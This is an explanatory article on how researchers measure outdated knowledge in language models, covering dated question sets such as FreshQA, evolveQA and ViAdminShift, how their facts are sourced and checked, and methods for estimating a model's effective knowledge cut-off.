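# Measuring Stale Knowledge in Language Models with Dated Questions

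## What stale knowledge is and what a dated question set measures

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit a very large collection of writing. The weights stay fixed after training, but facts change. Companies replace chief executives and cloud providers raise the limits on their services, while the model keeps giving the answers its training text supported. Answers that were once true but are now out of date are usually called stale knowledge.

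A dated question set measures how often a model gives outdated answers. Its builders collect facts that changed, record when each change took effect, ask a model about those facts, and compare its answers with what was true on a date they chose in advance. Most of the difficulty is in the comparison, because an answer can be wrong for several unrelated reasons, and whether it is true depends on the date it is checked against.

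### Why a model can hold two versions of one fact

A model often gives an outdated answer because its training text ended too early. It may also do so because the text spans many years and includes both the old and new versions of a fact. For example, articles from different seasons list the basketball player LeBron James with the Cavaliers and with the Lakers. Training generally ignores publication dates, so the model learns both teams as competing ways to complete the same sentence. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) called the result averaging, meaning that the model has low confidence in any of the correct answers.

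One study trained the same model twice on news from 2010 to 2018, once on plain text and once with the year written in front of each passage. On questions about facts that change, the version with years scored slightly higher, 29.6 against 28.1 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the right answer. The version without years did comparatively well on facts that held for a long time and badly on facts that held for less than five years. When it was wrong, it often named whoever had been more prominent over the training period.

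Models often give the old answer without hesitation, although averaging would lead one to expect some. Part of the reason may be that the training text contains more material supporting the old answer. A chief executive who served for ten years leaves ten years of press coverage, while a successor who took over shortly before the training text ended leaves a few months' worth. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar hypothesis but tests it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. The hypothesis is plausible but not yet well established.

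A model writes fluently about what its training text covered well, and the wording of a sentence doesn't change when it stops being true. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,511 questions about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something, using dated records from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested whether the usual warning signs, such as the model's uncertainty or inconsistency, identify facts that had changed since each model's training ended. Across six models, existing detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained for the purpose on the models' internal states scored 0.80 to 0.93. So the models carry some hint of which facts have probably changed, but they don't express it as doubt, and a reader who has only the answer needs an outside record with dates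 to check it.

### The basic terms

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights, or parameters, without search or supplied documents. A closed-book test isolates this knowledge by giving the model only the question and instructions. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) used the closed-book task for this purpose.

The restriction matters because search can hide a model's stale knowledge. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on weekly news-quiz questions. GPT-3 gave the exact answer 15.3% of the time without documents and 34.6% of the time with fresh web search results. When the search results did not contain the answer, it tended to give an outdated one. Parametric knowledge is therefore still worth measuring in a system that searches, since the model has only that knowledge to draw on when the search doesn't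 find the answer.

A model's cut-off is the date at which its knowledge ends. The stated cut-off is the date the developer gives. The effective cut-off is the date the model's behaviour suggests, and it can vary by subject. The two dates do not always match. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *FreshLLMs* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been exposed to material from after their stated cut-off.

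The reference date is the date as of which an answer must be right to count as current. An evolving fact is one whose correct answer changed at least once in the period the sources cover. For example, the number of regions in which Amazon's cloud business offered its search service Kendra went from 4 to 5 to 7. The definition is limited to that period because a fact that changed only before the earliest document looks static to anyone working from those documents. A brand-new fact does not qualify either, because it has no earlier answer for a model to repeat. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) separates new knowledge from updated knowledge that invalidates what came before.

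### Three failures inside one accuracy figure

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions about evolving facts correctly. The other 70% could contain any mixture of these:

- The model never met the new fact, because the change came after its training text ended or because hardly anyone wrote about it.
- The model took in the new fact and answers with the old one anyway.
- The model invents an answer that was not true at any date.

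A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error that need different repairs. More recent text or a search tool helps when the model lacks the newer fact, but a better prompt may be enough if that fact is already in the weights.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OLMo2 models on the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Winter Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. Before instruction training, only 4% of the models' replies were current as of their 2023 cut-off, while 81% were real answers from earlier years and 15% were invented. The 4% figure alone would therefore understate what the models knew. The instruction-trained versions invented answers only 5% of the time and refused to answer 54% of the prompts. Refusal is a fourth outcome, alongside current, outdated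 and invented answers, and a test that counts it as an ordinary error will make a cautious model look ignorant.

Other models invent names far more often. On questions where the office or owner had changed after the model's cut-off, Elbadry and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B gave a real former holder in 355 cases and a name that appears nowhere in the record in 864. For Gemma-2-9B the counts were 127 and 135. The counts of invented names are upper limits, because they would also include real holders missing from the record and names whose spelling did not match it. All these models are small (9 billion parameters at most), so the proportions are weak evidence about today's largest systems. But the proportions vary so much between models that they cannot be inferred from accuracy, and that applies to larger models too.

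A model that never encountered the new fact and a model that prefers the old one can give the same outdated name, so the answer alone does not reveal the cause. Hossain and colleagues separated the two cases by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a date inside the new holder's term, and comparing the probabilities the model gave the old and new names. If the old name is more probable without the date and the new name is more probable with it, the newer fact must be in the weights.

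The experiment tested four small base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. When the question had no date, the models preferred the old name to the new one in 53 to 54% of all records. Among the records where adding the date brought the new name up to a reasonable probability, only 4.1 to 10.3% showed a full reversal, from preferring the old name without the date to preferring the new name with it. In most of the other cases where the models preferred the old name, either the new name stayed too improbable to count as learned or the date did not clearly reverse the preference. A model can therefore know the new fact and still give the old one, but this accounted for a minority of outdated answers in this experiment.

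### Right at the cut-off, or right today

The reference date determines what a test measures. In an example from Elbadry and colleagues, a team had coach A until 2020, coach B from 2020 to 2023, and coach C from 2023 onward. Suppose a model with a 2022 cut-off is asked in 2026 who the coach is, and it names B. That is the latest answer it could have learned, so it is correct if the reference date is the cut-off but wrong if the reference date is 2026.

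A test can ask whether the model gives the latest answer available before its own cut-off. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, built the question set evolveQA on that principle, from dated cloud-service announcements and disease outbreak reports. For each model they discard every document published after the model's stated cut-off before they work out the right answers. Two models can therefore face the same question with different correct answers, and neither loses marks for events it had no chance to read about. An outdated answer on such a test is interesting, because a newer answer was in public documents before the cut-off and the model did not produce it. (Whether the newer document was actually in the training text is another matter, and developers seldom say.)

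A test can also grade answers by whether they are right today. This is what users of a model care about, and it is the rule in Vu and colleagues' question set, FreshQA, whose answer key they update as the world changes. But the score then partly measures the model's age. When Vu and colleagues tested GPT-4 in April 2023, with a stated cut-off of September 2021, it never scored above 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent matters. The nineteen months of events after the cut-off explain much of that result, so it is a poor measure of how well GPT-4 had learned earlier facts.

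An old answer can also be right today by chance. The paper's example is the Emmy for best drama. *Succession* was the most recent winner when the paper was written and had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could score a point by repeating the 2020 result.

The number of stale answers can differ widely depending on whether they are judged at the model's cut-off or at the date of the question. Of the 355 former holders that Llama-2-7B named in Elbadry and colleagues' data, 165 were still in office at the model's cut-off in September 2022. All 355 answers are stale at the date of the question, but those 165 are correct at the cut-off.

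### One fact in three formats

The same fact can also go to a model in different forms. Amazon Connect is Amazon's cloud service for running call centres, and other programs fetch its statistics through an interface named GetMetricDataV2. One of the evolving facts in evolveQA is how far back those statistics reach. The current answer is 90 days, and the wrong answer that Nakshatri and colleagues propose is 14 days. In simplified wording, the formats look like this:

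| Format | What the model gets | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | How many days of past data can a program fetch through GetMetricDataV2? | 90 days |
| Multiple-choice | The same question with a list of options, including 90 days and wrong figures such as 14 | The 90-day option |
| Yes/no pair | Two separate questions: Is the maximum 90 days? Is the maximum 14 days? | Yes to 90, no to 14 |

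The open-ended question requires the model to produce the figure itself. The multiple-choice version tests whether the model can recognise the right figure among wrong options (distractors). The yes/no pair detects a model that answers yes to everything, because such a model gets the 90-day question right and the 14-day question wrong.

Only some of these errors are evidence of staleness. In the multiple-choice version, Nakshatri and colleagues prefer once-valid answers as distractors, so a wrong choice is often outdated. In the yes/no pair, the wrong figure only has to be plausible. Accepting 14 days shows that a model's knowledge of the current limit is not firm, but it is evidence of outdated knowledge only if 14 days was an earlier limit.

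### Where dated question sets came from

TempLAMA, which Dhingra and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in 2022, consists of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements, each tied to a year because the right answer can change. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019. For StreamingQA (2022), Liška and colleagues dated every question and drew the answers from 14 years of time-stamped news, which let them compare a model trained on text up to the end of 2019 with one retrained on news through 2020. RealTime QA asks about the present. Kasai and colleagues posted about 30 quiz questions every week, scored the results both with and without answer options, and had a year of results by June 2023. Vu and colleagues released FreshQA later in 2023. They sorted its 600 questions by how fast the answer changes and included some that rest on a false premise. EvolvingQA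 followed within weeks. Kim and colleagues built it by comparing successive snapshots of Wikipedia and recording both the outdated and the updated answer when a fact had changed. Dated questions, time-stamped sources and pairs of old and new answers therefore all existed before evolveQA, a separate dataset, appeared in 2025. Nakshatri and colleagues added answers fitted to each model's own cut-off, facts found in ordinary dated documents, and the same fact in all three formats. In *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), Piryani, Mert and Jatowt object that the earlier sets mostly treat an answer as either current or outdated and ignore how quickly it is likely to change. Their own set sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, ranging from answers that should change within an hour to those that should never change.

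## Choosing dated sources and finding facts that changed

Finding a fact that changed requires a source that covers it at least twice and dates each mention. Wikidata stores old values, new values and dates together, which helps explain why so many question sets draw on it. Ordinary documents usually have a publication date but no list of what changed. Nakshatri and colleagues still chose ordinary documents for evolveQA. They argue that sets built on Wikidata lean towards popular subjects that models memorise easily, and that few other sources record changes this way. They therefore used a language model to detect the changes.

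### How evolveQA finds changing facts

The documents come from three public websites: Amazon's announcements about its cloud services (AWS), Microsoft's updates to its cloud, Azure, and the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News, whose reports run from 1997 to 2024. Nakshatri and colleagues copied the pages automatically. Several links on the Amazon site were missing, so for those they used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Every document needs a reliable date because later steps depend on putting the documents in chronological order.

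One language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does the reading and writing. A clustering program does the sorting. Amazon's search service Kendra, with its growing number of regions, can illustrate the steps:

1. The model reads each document and lists its main entities and the concepts it deals with. A notice that Kendra has opened in another region might yield the entity "Amazon Kendra" and the concept "regional availability". After looking at ten documents from each source, Nakshatri and colleagues settled on three concepts for a cloud notice and five for an outbreak report, which covers more ground.
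2. The model gives each entity one standard name, and the program gathers the variants that remain. If half the notices sat under "Kendra" and half under "Amazon Kendra", the history of the fact would have gaps, and the latest value might be in one of them.
3. The program clusters the concepts. It turns each phrase into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together, and then looks for dense groups. The model checks whether each group hangs together, names it and looks for groups that repeat one another.
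4. The documents that share an entity and a concept now form one collection. The program cuts them into chunks of three sentences and clusters the chunks. Each cluster should correspond to an attribute, meaning one specific property, such as the number of regions that offer Kendra. Short chunks help because one notice can report several facts.
5. The model looks for signs that the attribute changed over time and writes a question for each combination of entity, concept and attribute.
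6. A last round of filtering removes questions that ask for a list, questions that duplicate others, and questions about facts that never changed.

For the outbreak reports, Nakshatri and colleagues added a rule that only viruses could be entities. If the entity had been the WHO and the concept "prevention measures", the program would have pooled guidance on unrelated diseases, which could not have produced a specific question. Questions that ask for a list, such as the regions where hepatitis C has broken out, are a different problem because they require a complete record of outbreaks, which the WHO site does not have.

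*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) and *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) use triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Ronaldo, plays for, Al-Nassr". Triples suit facts that come in a standard form. Clustering derives the attributes from the documents, so it can find ones that few people would think to define in advance, such as how far back a call centre's statistics go. However, a cluster may cover more than one property, so the model has to judge whether it is about a single one.

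The procedure produced 922 questions: 550 from Amazon, 203 from Azure and 169 from the WHO. More than four in five concern cloud services, so a score on evolveQA mostly reflects how well a model has kept up with two companies' product notices. Models with a stated cut-off at the end of August 2024 get all 922 questions. Those with earlier cut-offs get fewer, down to 717 for a cut-off at the end of August 2023. Building the set cost about 400 dollars in model fees, or some 43 cents a question, far less than paying people to write and check the questions.

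### How far to trust the questions

Nakshatri and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand. They judged whether each question followed from its entity, concept and attribute (92% did), whether the attribute had changed over time (94%), and whether the question was specific and non-trivial (89%). Only 80% passed all three tests. About 92% of the answers attached to the questions were correct.

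These figures may be somewhat too high. The four annotators were among the paper's authors, and only one of them looked at each question, so the rate of agreement between annotators is unknown. With 100 questions, sampling error alone means the true value behind the 80% figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Half of the sample also consisted of questions that a tested model had answered correctly, whereas in the full test the models answered between 12% and 51% correctly, depending on the model and the source. Muddled questions are harder to answer correctly, so the sample probably contains too few of them.

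If one question in five fails a test, about 180 of the 922 fail. These failures affect the results in different ways. A question about a fact that never changed has no outdated answer, so it makes models look less stale than they are. A vague question is more likely to produce answers that match nothing in the key, which count as plain errors.

A bigger gap is that the number of changing facts the procedure missed is unknown, because no complete list exists of the facts that changed in these documents. Clustering requires at least five members per group, so a fact that changed once, across two brief notices, may never form an attribute. The 922 questions therefore probably over-represent facts that come up repeatedly. They can show that models give outdated answers about such facts, but not what share of all of Amazon's changed limits and prices a model has wrong.

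Outsiders can't easily check any of this yet. Nakshatri and colleagues promised to release their data once a venue accepted the paper, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a question set about a reform of Vietnam's provinces, is listed as unreleased. Withholding the data does keep the questions from leaking into the training text of later models.

### Four other places to look

The other sets differ mostly in how much of the work was already done in the source. The table leaves out sets built from news because they don't fit its columns well.

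| Question set | Where the changes come from | Size | Who writes the questions | Checks on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evolveQA | Dated product notices and outbreak reports | 922 questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Authors read 100 questions |
| Hossain and colleagues | Office-holder timelines in Wikidata | 8,746 changes | Fixed templates | Automatic rules; audit of 200 records unfinished |
| EvolvingQA | Monthly Wikipedia snapshots | 23,283 questions on edited facts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 reviews its own questions |
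| ViAdminShift | Official tables of one reform | 7,995 items, some on unchanged facts | Fixed templates | Second source, audit code, 53 manual checks |

### Office-holder timelines in Wikidata

Wikidata lists the holders of an office with start and end dates, so finding a change takes a database query and no language model. Hossain and colleagues queried five offices: head of government, head coach, chairperson, chief executive and head of state. They put the holders in order of start date and treated each pair of neighbours as a candidate change. A candidate then had to pass four automatic checks:

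- The old holder's term must end within 60 days of the new holder's start, in either direction. This allows for Wikidata's imprecise dates but excludes long vacancies and long overlaps.
- The old holder must have served at least 180 days, so that text naming them had time to build up.
- The office must have one holder at a time, and the holder must actually change.
- Both people must have a name in English in Wikidata.

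The change also had to fall between 2010 and 2024, and duplicates were removed. The handover at Deutsche Telekom passes because René Obermann's term as chief executive ended on 31 December 2013 and Timotheus Höttges started the next day. Stephen Harper's successive terms as Canadian prime minister fail because the officeholder did not change. The GNOME Foundation, a free-software organisation, fails because Wikidata lists two current chief executives.

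This method takes few resources, is repeatable, and gives the old answer, the new answer and the date of the change. It uses no language model that could invent a fact. But the checks only test whether the entries are consistent, so a record can pass all four even if a Wikidata editor entered the wrong person. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that "verified" means only that a record is consistent. They drew a sample of 200 records for people to audit, but the audit was unfinished when they published, so the error rate is unknown.

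Wikidata also has gaps, even for prominent subjects. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) aimed to pick subjects that any model should have met often: the 50 largest economies, 30 leading athletes and 25 major organisations. It still had to drop seven of the 105 by hand because Wikidata lacked the necessary entries. *EvolveBench* (2025) updated part of its Wikidata histories by hand, according to Phan and Nguyen. The gaps are probably worse for obscure subjects, and the checks would silently drop any office whose dates are missing.

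### Differences between Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia publishes monthly snapshots of its articles, and comparing two snapshots shows every passage that editors changed in between. This covers far more kinds of fact than a list of office-holders does. Kim and colleagues built EvolvingQA from the February to August 2023 snapshots. About 338,000 articles changed in the first month, and the team kept the 61,176 with more than 500 characters of changed text.

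GPT-3.5 then received the old and new versions of a passage, with a list of the names, numbers and dates in each. It first decided whether any fact had changed. If so, it wrote one short question and two answers, one for each month, taking both answers from the lists. GPT-3.5 also filtered out questions whose two answers meant the same thing, such as "28" and "Twenty-Eight", and questions whose answer the passage did not support. For example, it removed a question about which commuter railway had disappeared from a list in April 2023, because the passage did not show which one had.

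A snapshot shows when an editor changed a page, but the world may have changed long before or not at all. In the worked example in the GPT-3.5 prompt, the February article on Alaska stated that the state would be the 16th largest country if it were independent, and the March article stated 17th. Countries rarely change size in a month, so an editor was almost certainly correcting a mistake. If so, "16th" was never true, and a model that gives it is repeating an error, not an outdated fact. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that corrections of existing information are frequent in Wikipedia, that a few spelling and grammar changes got through their filters, and that real events can take time to appear.

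The number of questions about edited facts also varies suspiciously from month to month. It ranged from 1,672 in July to 8,462 in August, while the number of heavily edited articles stayed between 61,000 and 68,000 a month. Five times as many facts probably didn't change in August as in July. The way the passages were matched, or GPT-3.5's decisions about them, seems a more likely cause. A score averaged over the questions from all six months would give most of its weight to March and August.

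*DynaQuest* compares only infoboxes, the panels of short labelled facts beside Wikipedia articles. Edits to infoboxes are less likely to be stylistic, but they can still correct an error rather than record a change. Telling the two apart requires a second source that shows what was true at the earlier date.

### News reports

News articles are the best source of dates because they usually appear within a day or so of the event. They also cover court rulings, prices and disasters that no database tracks. StreamingQA and RealTime QA both use news articles.

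However, Kim and colleagues point out that StreamingQA relied on expert annotation and filtering, which left it with few points in time and no updates after its release, and that RealTime QA also needs manual annotation. In their comparison, neither set tests edited facts with an outdated answer stored beside the current one. Storing both answers is hard with news because a report of a change often leaves out the old fact. The builder then has to find an earlier article on the same fact, which may describe it in different words.

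An article also doesn't show when a fact stopped being true. A 2019 story that names a minister is good evidence for 2019, but the absence of a later story doesn't mean that the minister is still in office. The builder has to assume that someone would have reported a change, which is safe for a head of government but not for the head of a regional hospital.

The WHO reports in evolveQA are a kind of news, but they avoid some of the problems with news because a single authority publishes them all. The Amazon and Microsoft notices are safer still, since the company that makes the change also announces it. The publisher may leave something out, though. A company has more reason to announce a higher limit than the end of a little-used feature, so these notices may record expansions more reliably than withdrawals.

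### The official tables of one legal event

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen saw that one law had changed thousands of facts on a known day, and that the government had published a table matching old wards to new ones. They used fixed templates to turn the table into 7,995 items. The questions include which province a given commune belongs to and how to write an old address under the new system.

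No other source here allows such thorough checking. Phan and Nguyen compared the official table with a mapping that someone else had built from the government's merger portal. The two agreed on 10,564 of the table's 10,565 pairs of old and new wards. They settled the disagreements by checking the legal resolutions, and found three wrong codes and one missing pair in the official table. Separate audit code recomputed the answers to nearly all the items, and neither it nor 53 manual checks found an error. For comparison, some questions cover places that the reform did not change.

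This precision comes with a very narrow subject. All the items concern one reform in one country, in Vietnamese, and the number 7,995 overstates the independent evidence. Many items are the same question in three versions that differ only in an opening phrase. The communes of a former province also usually have the same new province as their answer, so a model that has learned about one merger can get dozens of items right. Phan and Nguyen allow for this by treating the old province as the unit in their statistics, so their main results on wards rest on 24 to 29 provinces.

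A test based on a single event also works only for models that have read about it. At least 20 of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested knew of the reform. For the others, wrong answers show only that their training ended too soon or that it contained little about Vietnam. Official tables go out of date too. Three more provinces became centrally run cities during 2026, so four of the items have answers that are right only for the original date.

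### What these methods select for

The easiest bias to see is the one toward famous subjects. When a model gives an outdated answer about a famous subject, its training data probably included the newer fact, so the error is some evidence of which version the model tends to produce. DyKnow uses presidents and star athletes for this reason. But a test of such subjects will overstate the performance of a model that people mostly use for less famous ones. With obscure subjects, many errors simply reflect missing knowledge.

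A builder using Wikidata doesn't have to make either choice. Heads of state and chief executives make up only 4.5% of Hossain and colleagues' set, which also includes thousands of coaches, company chairs and heads of government. Even when the question included a date, between 28 and 66% of the new names counted as known, depending on the model. So Nakshatri and colleagues' complaint about popular subjects applies to some Wikidata sets much more than to others.

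The mix of subjects affects the result, though. In the largest model that Hossain and colleagues tested, the share of cases where the model preferred the old name but could recover the new one was about three times as high for heads of state as for any of the three most common offices. Changing the mix can therefore change the overall figure even if the model stays the same. *EvoWiki* includes a measure of each subject's popularity, so results for famous and obscure subjects can be reported separately. That seems better than picking one correct mix.

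All the methods also favour facts with one short answer. Hossain and colleagues accept only offices with a single holder, and they reject caretakers and other complicated successions. Kim and colleagues require an answer from a list of names, numbers and dates. Phan and Nguyen never ask for the successor of a ward that the reform split in two, because it has no single successor. evolveQA includes some facts with several valid answers at once, but it also excludes list questions. Short single answers are much easier to mark, but this preference leaves out knowledge that changes gradually or has several parts, such as medical guidance, the steps of an application, or the conditions attached to a benefit. Out-of-date answers on these subjects could do a lot of harm, and a staleness rate measured on coaches and region counts is weak evidence of how often models give them.

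The last problem is that a model can answer correctly without knowing the new fact. One EvolvingQA question asks for the name of the railway station in Niimi where three lines meet, and the answer is Niimi station. Another asks who proposed to scrap France's television licence fee if re-elected as president in 2022, which anyone who knows who was president can answer. Both are in the part of the set about new facts. The starting model, whose Wikipedia training data ended in February 2023, gave the exact answer to 4.0 to 5.2% of the questions in that part, depending on the month. After further training on the newer articles, it scored 3.4 to 5.2%. Scores this low may mean that the training barely worked, but they also can't distinguish learning from guessing.

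ViAdminShift has a similar problem. In 779 items, the question already contains the new ward's name, usually as part of the old address, so a model can copy it. Phan and Nguyen kept these items in the set but listed them and excluded them from the comparison of changed and unchanged places. Removing them changed no model's closed-book accuracy by more than 4.1 percentage points. Cloud limits tend to rise, so a model offered several figures could do well by guessing the largest.

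A direct way to find questions that can be guessed is to test the whole set on a model whose training ended before any of the changes. Its training data can't contain the new answers, so apart from the occasional coincidence, any question it gets right is one that other models could have guessed too. Kim and colleagues could run that test because they controlled their starting model's training data. For most commercial models, someone building a question set has only the stated cut-off, which is not always right.

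## Finding when a model's knowledge ends

An old answer counts as stale only if the model had a chance to learn the newer one, so a test needs a date for the end of the model's knowledge. Nakshatri and colleagues took the dates for their twelve models from the providers' websites, but such dates can be wrong. If the date is too late, the test counts answers as stale when the model had no chance to learn the newer ones, and if it is too early, the test can mark a correct, newer answer as wrong.

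### What a stated cut-off leaves open

Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cut-off. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that the model's knowledge of some fields stops at January 2025. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found no date in the official sources for four recent Qwen models from Alibaba.

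A stated cut-off date may also cover only the main training text. Developers then train the model on later material, such as users' preferences between answers, which can add a little newer knowledge. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the date as guidance for users, not a guarantee. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cut-off of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it said there was no public record of a meeting. When they told the model that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November, and the right city. The model may have guessed, since the press had discussed a possible visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm a leak.

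Asking a model for its cut-off date is less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the cut-offs reported by 35 models with the dates their developers gave. GPT-OSS-120B reported September 2021, while OpenAI gives July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 reported April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 reported the date Meta publishes, but a model can match because its developer trained it to repeat the date.

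### Comparing old and new versions of a page

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cut-off that differs from the stated one and differs between sources. The paper estimates this cut-off without questions, using monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the opening of every version, using perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts each next word better. They averaged perplexity over the pages for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and rescaled the curve to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the one whose version of Wikipedia the model fits best.

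For three models trained on a public collection called the Pile, the low point fell in March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. The two dates matched less closely for newer models. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet the model fitted versions from mid-2019 best.

Because the training data was public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Many came from general web crawls, and a crawl made in 2023 still picks up copies of pages dating back to 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss near-copies, such as two versions of an article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers. A comparison using the Pile, which deliberately includes its Wikipedia copy three times, strongly supports this explanation. When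 researchers trained a model on a version without the extra copies, its best-fitting date moved earlier.

This supports the idea that models give old answers partly because the training text contains more of them. It also makes the method a poor way to set the cutoff date for a staleness test. RedPajama trained on the 2023 pages, so a test that put the end of its knowledge in mid-2019 would count 2019 answers as current and miss the staleness it was meant to measure. A probe for that purpose should use questions about new events, which have no earlier version in the training text. Measuring perplexity also requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which many commercial services don't provide.

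### Looking for sudden drops in news knowledge

Pęzik and colleagues ask models about news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped those about the same story, and had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions. They then checked every question by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They rejected questions a person could have answered in advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo, and accepted ones such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

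Each model gets the question and is told not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then scores the reply from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On 500 answers, its scores agreed well with those of two people (0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The PELT algorithm then orders the scores by event date and splits them into stretches. It chooses cuts that keep the scores in each stretch close to that stretch's average, and it adds a penalty for every cut so that small fluctuations don't produce extra ones. Nobody has to set the number of drops in advance.

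The program found two drops in Claude Sonnet 4's scores. The average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The December 2024 drop is within a month or so of Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop may reflect a main round of training that ended in early 2023, with more selective additions later.

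The paper's own results give a reason to doubt that. Twelve of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their earliest drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same month. The same pattern would appear if, from that month on, the questions were harder or the web text that all the companies use contained less news. December 2024 is the better estimate of when Sonnet 4's knowledge ends.

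Seven of the models are also in evolveQA, so the dates that Nakshatri and colleagues relied on can be compared with measured ones.

| Model | Stated cut-off used for evolveQA | Latest drop found by Pęzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | April 2024 | March 2024 |
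| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | May 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | March 2024 |

All seven drops come roughly two to nine months before the stated date. This has a moderate effect on evolveQA. Llama 4 Scout is asked all 922 questions, while a model with a cut-off at the end of April 2024 is asked 818. The other 104 questions are about facts whose first recorded change came after April. If Scout's knowledge of cloud notices and outbreaks also ended in March, it could not have known about those changes, and its old answers are not evidence of stale knowledge. However, general news may not be a good guide to cloud notices, and the measured date can be too early if a model is cautious.

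### Fitting a slope to monthly scores

A model's knowledge often fades over several months, and methods that look for sudden drops handle this badly. Li and colleagues designed their test for a gradual decline. They wrote 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the American market. A typical question asks on which day of August 2024 the S&P 500 share index closed lowest. Each month has the same mix of four subjects: the economy and policy, industries, market-wide prices, and single assets.

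A model answers every question three times, with no search and no option to decline. The window runs from twelve months before the model's release to the release month. The procedure then has three steps.

1. The program tests whether accuracy fell at all. It tries every way of splitting the window into an earlier and a later part, and requires the earlier part to beat both the later part and the 25% that guessing would give. Corrections for the many comparisons keep the chance of a false alarm for each model at 5% or less. If there is no acceptable decline, the window grows by six months into the past.
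2. It fits a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to the monthly scores:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = L + (H - L)\cdot\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{b - t}{b - a}\right)\right)$$

Here *H* and *L* are the two plateau levels, *a* is the last month of the high plateau and *b* is the first month of the low one. The program tries every allowed pair of months and keeps the pair with the smallest squared error. Li and colleagues report *b* as the end of the model's knowledge.
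3. It repeats these steps on 1,000 resampled versions of the question set and reports how much the date changes.

For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the fit gives a cut-off of June 2026. This result is very stable, as 97.4% of the resampled versions also give June. The model's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points between the first four and last four months of the window, compared with about 4 points for older models on the same questions. OpenAI states a cut-off of 30 April 2026 but also discloses that it collected some of the training data as late as August, which would explain the model's knowledge past April.

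June is the end of the decline, however, and a model has already lost a good deal of knowledge by then. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also has a measured date of June, four months after its stated cut-off of 16 February 2026. Its decline began after November 2025, so even the stated date falls partway through the decline and is already late for a staleness test.

The estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 is much less certain. The model's accuracy fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, and the fit gives February 2025, which matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge. But the model was never far above the 25% that guessing gives, which makes the end of its knowledge harder to detect, and with 200 questions a month, sampling error alone is about 3 points. Only 45.7% of the resampled versions gave February. About a tenth gave no date, and the middle 90% of the dates from the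 rest ran from July 2024 to April 2025. None of the four subjects gave a usable date on its own.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found an even earlier cut-off for Haiku 4.5. It measures the cut-off on the task the model will later perform, here reasoning about dated economic data. The test gives the model only a date, asks 20 times which way things went, and takes the last month in which the model's tendency to recall an outcome stays above a threshold. For Haiku 4.5, that month was four months before the stated cut-off of February 2025. Of the seven models with both a measured and an official cut-off, the measured date was earlier for five, by up to eight months, the same for one, and a month later for one.

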